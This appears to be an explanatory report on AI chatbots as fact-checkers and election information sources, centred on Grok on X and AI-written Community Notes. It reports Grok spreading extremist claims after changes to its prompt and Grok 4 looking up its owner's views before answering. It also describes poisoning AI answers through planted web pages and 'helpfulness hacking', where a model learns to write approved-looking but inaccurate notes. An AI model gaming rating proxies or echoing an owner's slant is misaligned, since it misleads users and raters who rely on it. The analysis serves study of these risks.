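| False answers as a share of all failures to answer correctly | 37% | 100% |

The last row shows how often a model answered wrongly, rather than declining, when it did not give a correct answer. This is easy to confuse with the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would score 100%, though only 5% of its answers would be wrong. A weaker model that got 40 right and declined the other 60 would score zero.

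By August 2025 the chatbots were giving more false answers and more acceptable ones. Of the 31 percentage points of questions they had previously declined, about 14 became acceptable answers and 17 became false ones, which makes $p$ about 45%. By the formula above, answering was worth it only if a false answer did less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a right answer did good. That may be true of an idle question about a celebrity, but hardly of a voting deadline, where following the advice to "ask your county's election office" would take the user a few minutes.

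### Pages written to change the answer

Answer engines draw on web pages, so outsiders can influence their answers by publishing pages of their own. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tried this with a blog post about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that he had made up. When he searched a day later, Google's answer also ranked him first and mentioned the made-up championship.

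Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* explains that planted text can also get into a model's training data. The text has no effect until someone trains a new model on it, but its influence is then harder to trace because there may be no link to follow.

Germain's trick worked on a subject that no one else had written about, a gap that researchers call a data void. On a well-covered subject, a planted page competes with many accurate ones, and the models seem to do much better. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on familiar false claims about elections, such as widespread voting by noncitizens. No model endorsed the claims in more than 4% of its English answers, although Muse Spark hedged in 22% and Gemini in 18%. Reporters and officials had been rebutting such claims for years, so the models had plenty of accurate material to retrieve.

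The danger therefore depends on the question. Researchers will probably find little effect if they test famous falsehoods, but a large one if they test questions that few good pages answer. Google dismissed most examples like Germain's as searches that people wouldn't actually make. Few people look up hot-dog-eating journalists, but a question about ballot drop boxes in a small county may also have only one or two good pages to draw on, or possibly none if the county hasn't put its rules online. Officials can close this gap cheaply by publishing the rules in a form that search tools can read.

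Companies that run answer engines have far more influence over which sources are cited than anyone who plants a page. In October 2026, the tools in the nonprofit's election test suddenly cited social media much less. In the data as a whole, they cited campaign websites slightly less often than social media, but that month they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. In the June test, only Meta's model tended to cite social media, and it favoured Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Those citations did not make its answers measurably less accurate, but users had no say in the choice of sources and little chance of noticing it.

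Answer engines may also weaken the sources they rely on. According to the EBU and BBC report, the *Financial Times* has reported a fall of 25–30% in readers arriving from search. This suggests that AI summaries may be drawing people away from publishers. Errors can also damage trust in publishers, since 42% of British adults say they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained mistakes. Local and regional newspapers are especially vulnerable. They supplied 17% of the citations in the nonprofit's election test, more than the national press, and if they close, answer engines will have no reliable page to retrieve for more local questions.

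## Grok as a fact-checker on X

On X, formerly Twitter, someone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and the chatbot Grok answers publicly underneath, whereas most chatbots answer in private. Elon Musk's companies run both X and Grok, so the same owner controls the platform where a claim spreads and the tool many users check it with.

Asking Grok to check facts became more widespread after December 2024, when people who don't pay for X got access to it, according to DW. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. The latest version of the paper counts 1,555,275 requests, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). An earlier version put fact-checking at 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. "@grok is this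 true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to the publication Indicator.

The full number is probably much higher, because these counts leave out other languages. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, and only 48.9% of the requests were in English. About 18% of requests asked Grok to verify something, and another 37% asked for other information. Most people were only trying it out, since 77% of users in the sample made a single request.

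Few people besides the person who asked see a typical answer from Grok. The median reply in that sample appeared on someone's screen 44 times and got no likes, reposts or replies, though a few replies under viral posts may reach far more people, and habits may have changed since those first months. Answers also come late. Grok took about a minute to reply in early 2026, but the median request for verification in the 2025 sample came six hours after the post, when many people would already have read the claim. Community Notes, which X users write and rate, appear on the post itself, but only 3.3% of the doubted posts that Wack and Warren studied had one.

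As of October 2026, X no longer lets Grok reply to non-paying users when demand is high. Demand probably peaks during major news events, when Grok's answers are also least reliable.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the same posts as Grok. The results differ between versions of the paper.

| | Earlier version (100 posts) | Latest version (188 posts) |
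|---|---|---|
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the earlier version, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than they agreed with one another. In the latest version, the gap is only 1.4 percentage points. More than half of the narrowing came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with one another, so the smaller gap is only partly due to Grok agreeing with them more.

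An agreement rate of 57.9% does not mean that Grok was right 57.9% of the time. Even a bot that was always right would disagree with a fact-checker whenever the fact-checker was wrong. Suppose each fact-checker is right with probability $f$ and Grok with probability $g$, that their mistakes are independent, and that two mistaken raters never choose the same wrong rating. Then

$$f^2 = 0.593 \quad\text{and}\quad gf = 0.579,$$

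which gives $f \approx 77\%$ and $g \approx 75\%$. These assumptions are too neat, and some posts have no single correct rating. But the example shows that a low agreement rate is compatible with fairly good accuracy.

Agreement between raters can also make a bot look more accurate than it is, because raters who use the same sources tend to make the same mistakes. In June 2025, a false story claimed that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard reported that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed it. A user who asked one bot to check the other would have become more confident in the false story.

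The two bots often differ, however. In the earlier version of the paper, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The wording of a request can also affect the answer. The Quint describes a dispute in India in which both bots called a claim true, but Perplexity's answer changed after another user reworded the question.

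A post can be true and still mislead, for instance by presenting an old event as a new one. Someone who asks a bot "Is this true?" about such a post may get an accurate "yes" and still be misled, which explains some of the bots' apparent mistakes. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that the bots gave a "true" rating to between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. Wack and Warren examined the notes displayed on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37% of them addressed context, framing or side details rather than the central claim.

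The bot on X also did worse than the same model did through the developer interface. In a summary of the earlier results, Rand reports that Grok 4 agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time through that interface, as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Anyone who tests Grok only that way may therefore overestimate the quality of the answers people get on X.

### Doubts about true posts

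People sometimes reject true information, and most fact-checking does little about it. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose to examine claims that look false. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true". Grok checks whatever people ask about, so its replies give a rare view of what people doubt.

Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day with those phrases alone. They left out deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, then had a Claude model sort Grok's answers by verdict.

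Of all the posts for which Grok gave an answer, it rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and it declined to judge the remaining 2.1%. Of the 19,042 posts it rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. About a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no question, as when a user tags Grok to mock somebody, but excluding these raised the share rated true only to 53.2%.

These are Grok's own verdicts, not checked against an independent ground truth. Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, though the two may share some errors. The finding that about half of the doubted posts were true can be roughly right even if many verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If Grok misjudged one in five true posts and one in five false posts, the real share would be about 52%, but that would not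 help the people who got wrong answers.

Users get little help in spotting Grok's errors. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without citing any support.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on a series of claims, with the documents behind each verdict one click away. Participants found the documents more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it was. They opened the documents less often when the AI also gave a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. Most of Grok's answers on X give an explanation without the documents behind it.

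### Breaking news

Checking a well-known rumour mostly means finding what others have already written about it, but in the first hours of a war or a shooting, nobody has written anything reliable yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the start of that conflict and found that Grok's verifications were often inaccurate or contradicted one another.

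Grok has particular trouble checking images. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted genuine photographs in 2025, one Grok reply said they dated from 2021, when American troops left Afghanistan. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that ChatGPT made the same mistake, and that people used both answers to accuse Newsom of sharing fakes. A wrong public answer can mislead the person who asked, and others can also cite it as proof.

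Newer models have not solved this. Mantzarlis, a journalist who tracks digital deception, lists Grok's false answers about American strikes on Iran, Alex Pretti's killing and the attack at Bondi Beach. In *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026), he advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving stories, although its assessments may be more right than wrong overall.

Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact have tested Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models by asking them about claims just before Full Fact publishes its own articles on those claims. Because the articles aren't online yet, the chatbots cannot simply repeat their conclusions. Full Fact found multiple errors in the chatbots' answers, including false statements about where war footage came from.

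Grok can repeat corrections that professional fact-checkers have already published. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) studied a year of replies that mentioned Factnameh, a professional fact-checking organisation. During the 2026 war in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material, but in other cases gave accurate answers and cited fact-checkers. A platform that replaced its fact-checkers with a chatbot would therefore remove some of the work the chatbot relies on.

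### What the owner can change

A company can influence a chatbot's answers by retraining the model, which is slow, or by rewriting the instructions sent with every question, which takes minutes. Two incidents in 2025 showed how quickly the second method can change what people read on X.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI, the company behind Grok, said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions. The change required Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, which broke company policy. xAI promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

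On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In its apology four days later, xAI blamed a change to the code that feeds the bot and said the language model itself was not the cause. For 16 hours, the change had given Grok old instructions to be blunt, not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts by X users.

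xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the following day. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its search log showed that it had looked up Musk's posts on the subject, although Willison could find no instruction to do so. xAI later explained that when users asked the model for its opinion, it looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would match the company's. The company then changed the instructions to prevent this.

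People noticed the May and July changes because the results were absurd. An instruction that made only the answers about South Africa slightly one-sided could have lasted much longer. Publishing the standing instructions helps, but the July instructions came in through other code, and nobody had written an instruction for Grok 4 to consult Musk, so outsiders also need to test Grok's answers.

Grok's owner can also influence its sources. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's articles were often copied almost entirely from Wikipedia. Where they differed, the new material was more error-prone and had worse sources.

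A comparison of average accuracy could miss slanted passages. If 95% of an article is copied from Wikipedia, it will score nearly as well as Wikipedia even if the other 5%, where the owner's choices show, is slanted. Many of the articles are also labeled "Fact-checked by Grok", so the only visible check comes from the tool that wrote them.

According to Mantzarlis, Grok's fact-checks on X still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters as of March 2026, even though Musk has disparaged both. But X's users would have no say if xAI decided to replace Wikipedia with Grokipedia.

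### A fact-checker with a political slant

Such control matters only if a slanted assistant can change people's minds. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with two fact-checking chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was told to express left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Both also had to consult professional fact-checkers where possible and begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

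In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed four of them with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one of the chatbots and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

| | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
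| True headline, first experiment | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| True headline, second experiment | +1.09 | −1.02 |
| False headline, first experiment | −0.78 | +0.45 |
| False headline, second experiment | −0.85 | +0.27 |

On true headlines, wrong verdicts hurt about as much as correct ones helped. The chatbots still helped overall because they labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. However, the wrong verdicts were not randomly assigned. People may already have been unsure about the headlines the chatbots got wrong, which would make them easier to sway.

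The chatbots' politics made surprisingly little difference. People lowered their trust in false headlines just as much when the correction came from a chatbot they saw as politically distant. Politics mattered only when a true headline favoured the side they opposed. In those cases, a distant chatbot raised trust less than a moderate one did. This suggests that people will accept unwelcome corrections from a source they would not have picked. It also means that a slanted chatbot could mislead people who disagree with its politics as well as those who agree.

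These chatbots were slanted in their sources and tone, but they still had to give a verdict and consult fact-checkers, which kept most of their answers accurate. An owner who wanted to mislead people would not add those safeguards.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) removed them and tested opinions rather than trust in headlines. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar policies and a city budget with GPT-3.5, an older model instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants did not know about the slant. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

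Noticing the slant did not reduce its effect. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but this was only a correlation. The experiment measured choices right after the conversation, so it cannot show whether people's views changed permanently.

A chatbot's answer can also be slanted even if every sentence in it passes a fact-check. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes a 2026 Yale study in which chatbots' factually accurate accounts of historical events shifted people's opinions through framing alone. The effects were modest, but the researchers suggest they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

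### Whether chatbots could restore shared facts

The philosopher Dan Williams draws a more hopeful conclusion from Grok's history. Musk set out to build an "anti-woke" chatbot, yet its answers have kept converging with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and with expert opinion, according to Hvylya's account of Williams's essay. If all the major chatbots give much the same well-founded answers, people who read different newspapers and follow different politicians could again share a set of facts.

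There is a good deal of evidence that Grok agrees with other leading AI models, including a study reported by PsyPost in which its judgements mirrored theirs. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing among the tested models, all released by late summer 2025. Renault and colleagues found that Grok rated posts by Republicans false more often than posts by Democrats, even though its users were more likely to be Republicans. This does not show that Republicans post more falsehoods overall, since the bots rated only posts that somebody had asked about, but one would not expect it from a pro-Republican tool.

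Chatbots also handle some foreign propaganda well. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

The models probably converge because they learn from much the same text and search much the same web. That makes it hard to push one of them far from the others without visible damage, as xAI found in July 2025. It also means that agreement among ten chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources. On contentious political questions, the chatbots may share a slant. Free Systems reports that even Democrats thought almost all the models leaned left on these questions.

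For a fact-check to help, people also have to believe it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from LLMs made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. However, when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity. Rand adds that trust in Grok is highly polarised, and sees a first sign of political groups relying on different AIs to judge what is true.

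People's choice of bot already splits along party lines. On X, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to ask Perplexity. In a study by He and colleagues that let people choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. X users are similarly free to avoid a bot they distrust.

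The partisan split in trust may matter less than whether AI fact-checkers give similar answers. If they do, a Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity can end up believing the same thing. Grok may even be better placed to correct Republicans because many of them trust it. Party loyalty doesn't always stop people from accepting corrections. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which fact-checks worked on Republicans, especially when an AI did the checking.

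Grok and Perplexity currently give only fairly similar answers. They flatly contradicted each other on about one post in seven, and they could drift further apart. Musk has a reason to make Grok agree more with its heaviest users, because they may leave if it keeps telling them they are wrong. Anyone could check for this drift by giving the same claims to several bots every month and publishing the answers. The questions would have to go through the bots' public accounts on X, because Grok's developer interface has given different results.

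## Community Notes written by AI

When Grok checks a post, readers get a single model's verdict, whereas X displays a Community Note only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. X admitted its first official AI note writers in September 2025. By June 2026, AI was writing more than half of the notes X displayed, although people still did all the rating.

Notes can reduce the spread of a post if they appear early enough. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X displays only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of its eventual viewers have already seen it. AI can write notes much faster than volunteers, but every note still has to wait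 for ratings.

### How X scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply averaged these ratings, the side with more raters would win. The bridging algorithm instead fits a model that predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is how generous raters are in general, and $i_u$ is how much more or less generous this rater is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The algorithm infers these viewpoints from past ratings, and in practice they correspond closely to left and right in politics. The last term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal after accounting for the other terms. This is the note's score, and X displays the note only if the score reaches 0.4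 and the note meets some further conditions, such as a limit on how far it leans to one side.

Suppose $\mu = 0.2$ and two raters have intercepts ($i_u$) of 0 and factors of +1 and −1. The first finds a note helpful and the second does not:

$$1 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n \quad\text{and}\quad 0 = 0.2 + i_n - f_n.$$

Adding the equations gives $i_n = 0.3$, which is too low. If both raters find the note helpful, $i_n = 0.8$, twice the threshold.

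More support from the same side would not raise the first note's score. If nine raters with a factor of +1 found it helpful and one with a factor of −1 did not, the same two equations would hold, so the score would still be 0.3 even though 90% of raters liked the note.

The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty on large values that pulls scores towards zero. It has the most effect on notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing. If $k$ is the number of real ratings and $\bar{r}$ is their average after subtracting the other terms in the model, then roughly

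$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k+9}.$$

The note that both raters liked has $\bar{r} = 0.8$, so it would score only 0.15 after two ratings and would need nine equally good ratings to reach 0.4. This makes it harder for a few lucky or coordinated ratings to get a bad note displayed, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte found that about a third of the waiting notes that had failed only on their score would have passed with enough further ratings like the ones they already had.

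A high score means that people with different views found a note helpful, so the score is a proxy for accuracy. The algorithm is good at stopping notes that only one side believes, but it cannot stop errors that raters on both sides miss.

### The plan for AI to write and people to judge

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting LLMs write notes. Several of them worked on Community Notes at X. They argued that people trust the notes because of who rates them, so it matters less who drafts them. LLMs would research claims and write notes on a scale that volunteers could not match, and only people would rate the notes. Volunteers could still write notes, and would be especially useful for breaking news and niche subjects.

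Developers would also use the ratings to train the models, a method the proposal calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. They would first train a model to predict how people with various viewpoints would rate a draft. They would then calculate the draft's likely $i_n$ from these predictions and use it as the reward when training the LLM. To earn a high reward, a note would have to please people who normally disagree, whereas a reply in ordinary chatbot training can earn one by pleasing a typical rater.

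Li and colleagues warned that a model trained to get high scores might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are inaccurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". This is another example of Goodhart's law, with $i_n$ as the proxy. The danger could grow as models improve, because a better model can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Li and colleagues suggested having one AI argue against a note and another defend it, so that raters could judge the arguments on both sides and not just a polished text.

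They also worried that volunteers would lose interest, that notes would converge on one bland, inoffensive style, and that raters would have too much to read.

X's rules give AI writers a strong reason to seek raters' approval. A new writer submits 50 trial notes. Software checks that the links work and the language is not abusive, and a model trained on past ratings predicts how well people would receive the notes. After the trial, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. None of these checks tests whether a note is true, so raters have to judge that.

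### Two comparisons with opposite results

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street, analysed all 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026.

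| | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | Human notes in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.07% | 18.02% | Those on posts that their AI writer also covered |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | All those on X |

The AI's success rate differs somewhat between the studies, but the human rate differs by a factor of two, probably because the studies included human notes on different kinds of posts. X gives AI writers lists of posts that users have already flagged as misleading, so Li and Bakker's human notes were all on flagged posts. Such posts tend to attract attention, and notes on them get more ratings. R Street's human notes also include notes on posts that hardly anyone saw and many warnings about cryptocurrency spam. R Street therefore compared AI notes on flagged posts with human notes on all kinds of posts.

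In Li and Bakker's test, the AI notes did worse largely because they were late. Volunteers can write about a post as soon as they see it, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22. By the formula above, if both notes had $\bar{r} = 0.5$, the human note would score about 0.43 and the AI note about 0.35, so X would display only the human one. Nearly half of the posts that the AI wrote about had no human note, and those posts may have attracted fewer raters.

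Li and Bakker therefore also looked at individual ratings, which lateness affects less. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. Left-leaning raters showed nearly the same preference, while right-leaning raters scored the two about equally. The advantage was smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person rated both notes the same. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human one in 13.2%.

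Raters in this test thus liked the AI notes at least as much as the human ones, but any advantage was small. R Street reports a larger advantage. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters approved 88.8% of those by AI and 68.5% of those by people. This measure leaves out notes that too few people rated, but it does not correct for differences between the posts that AI and people wrote notes on.

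Both studies found that raters who criticised an AI note were more likely to say the post didn't need a note than raters who criticised a human one. The AI writers often took jokes and opinions literally. In one of R Street's examples, an AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a pop-culture joke. R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

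### X becomes the main writer

In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* counted eight official AI writers, which produced 5% to 10% of the notes X displayed each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers produced 50.3%, according to Indicator. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at Musk's company SpaceXAI, reported that X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June.

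Outsiders had trouble finding out who ran the AI accounts. R Street said it could not identify the operators, yet it argued against new AI regulation partly on the grounds that small developers ran the most productive accounts. In May, Indicator described the people with growing power over the notes as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October, DiResta (2026) had reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the programme.

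The Community Writer starts with posts where users have requested a note or asked Grok whether a claim is true. One model predicts which of these posts could end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research the selected posts and draft notes. One of them, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful, so X has put at least part of the 2025 training plan into practice. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After the system submits a note, it checks the ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail.

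This filtering removes most posts before people see a note. In June, the largest of X's lists contained 682,889 posts. The system wrote drafts for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and 946 of those posts ended up with a displayed note.

X defends the system by saying that people remain in charge. Raters can reject any AI note, and the same scoring rule applies whoever wrote it. X publishes the scoring code, notes and ratings, which let outside researchers do most of the studies in this section. It has also released the Community Writer's code and prompts. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. The Community Writer also needs fewer ratings per displayed note than other writers do. In June, it produced 52% of the displayed notes but received only 22% of the ratings.

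These benefits are substantial, and X has much less control over the notes than over Grok's replies. To get a slanted note displayed, X would have to persuade people on both sides to approve it.

However, raters can judge only the notes that someone writes. If the Community Writer ignored false claims on a certain subject, raters would have nothing to reject. This could happen unintentionally, because the system looks for posts where a note is likely to win approval. It may therefore skip the subjects people disagree about most, even when a claim is plainly false. Volunteers and other AI writers can fill such gaps, but there may be fewer of them the more X's own system dominates.

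Openness has limits too. CN Grok's published prompt is short and explains little of its behaviour, because the model learned to write notes during training. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer has to follow the same rules as any other AI writer. But X forbids developers to train foundation models on its content, which may make it hard for a competitor to build anything like CN Grok.

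### Whether AI drives volunteers away

The number of volunteers was already falling before AI writers arrived. Between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, and the number mostly declined in 2025, according to Indicator. Among people who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the study behind these figures, warned that AI writers and Grok could reduce participation further, but said the size of this threat was hard to measure.

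AI notes could cause this by taking up raters' attention, so that fewer volunteers see their own notes displayed and more of them give up. Volunteers whose first note scored just above 0.4, the threshold for display, were 5% more likely to write another than those whose first note fell just short. This effect is small. If AI halved a newcomer's chance of having their first note displayed from 9% to 4.5%, the share of newcomers who wrote again would fall by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Volunteers would have to be leaving for other reasons too, perhaps because they feel they are no longer needed.

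R Street found no sign up to March 2026 that AI writers were displacing human ones. People kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. But AI writers wrote only about an eighth of new notes by the end of that period, whereas the Community Writer alone wrote 41% in June.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as adding to the notes people write. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. They take the first figure as a sign that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That may well be true, but AI notes displacing human ones could produce the same figure. Some of those people would have written a note themselves if the AI had not already written one, though it is not known how many.

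X's own figures suggest that AI has mostly added notes but has also replaced some. If X displayed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived, an 86% increase would bring the total to 186. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as in June, that would be about 97 notes, leaving 89 for everyone else, including other AI writers. Displayed notes written by people would therefore have fallen by at least 11%, though some of that drop might have happened without AI. X could measure the effect directly by keeping AI writers away from a random selection of posts and counting the human notes that appeared on them.

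X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, experienced volunteers have been able to request a Collaborative Note, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) found that the suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. Yet X displayed only 1.8% of these notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone.

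A shortage of raters seems to cause much of the problem. Half of the Collaborative Notes had five raters or fewer, and most people who rated the first version did not rate the second. Some volunteers also objected to the use of AI, in about one in twenty suggestions. Still, 76.5% of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other proposed note, so the feature may reach posts that other writers neglect.

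### The No Kings note

On 18 October 2025, MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large crowd in Boston at one of that day's "No Kings" protests. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note falsely saying the video was from 2017. PolitiFact (2025) confirmed with a television monitoring service that MSNBC had broadcast the footage that day, and found similar footage from four Boston-area stations. The links in the note did not support its claim.

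Raters never approved the note, so X did not display it to ordinary users. But contributors can see proposed notes to rate them, and somebody took a screenshot. Posts on X cited the screenshot as proof that MSNBC had committed fraud, and Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of dishonestly sharing an old video. Some of Grok's replies repeated the claim. The AI writer later corrected itself, according to CJR, and Cruz's post disappeared.

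The label on the draft did not prevent any of this. A screenshot published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2025) clearly shows the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings" above the note. People who wanted to believe the claim could treat the draft as a finding, and those who had never rated a note may not have known it was only a draft.

Figures on displayed notes don't measure this kind of harm. In R Street's data, the No Kings note would count only as one that X did not display. An editor at NewsGuard told CJR that she could not remember another false note spreading by screenshot before people had finished rating it, so such cases may be rare. But AI writers produce many drafts, and some users can see each one before anyone has approved it.

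The Community Writer now has a check that could catch this mistake. If a draft says that a video is old, one of the models compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages to confirm that the pages contain exactly the same footage. The check applies only to X's own system, so other AI writers can still submit notes without it.

### Accuracy and approval

Before AI began writing notes, there was good evidence that displayed notes were accurate on at least one subject. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. None of the large comparisons of AI and human notes included a similar accuracy check. They measured how people rated the notes, so they cannot show whether AI notes are more accurate or just more agreeable to read.

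The reasons raters give suggest that the advantage of AI notes lies in their tone and sources. In Li and Bakker's test, raters were more likely to praise AI notes than human ones for good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. But when raters had criticisms, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). A model that was hacking the score could learn to imitate good tone and sourcing.

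The AI notes cited better sources. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of them and 1.6% of the human notes, while 18.7% of the human notes cited posts on X. Volunteers sometimes use AI too, and 2.6% of their notes linked to Grok. But many raters probably do not check whether the linked page supports the note's claim.

Accuracy is likely to vary by subject. Raters preferred Li and Bakker's AI notes most clearly on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. R Street found that AI writers flagged manipulated images and videos about three times as often as people did, and attributed this to AI being naturally good at spotting them, but it did not check how many of the flags were correct.

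Raters catch some of the AI's errors. CJR found a note that said an event in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended, and another that called him a private citizen. Raters kept both from appearing. But these mistakes were easy to spot because almost everyone knows who the president is. A wrong figure in a note about crop yields would be much harder to catch, particularly if the note was well written.

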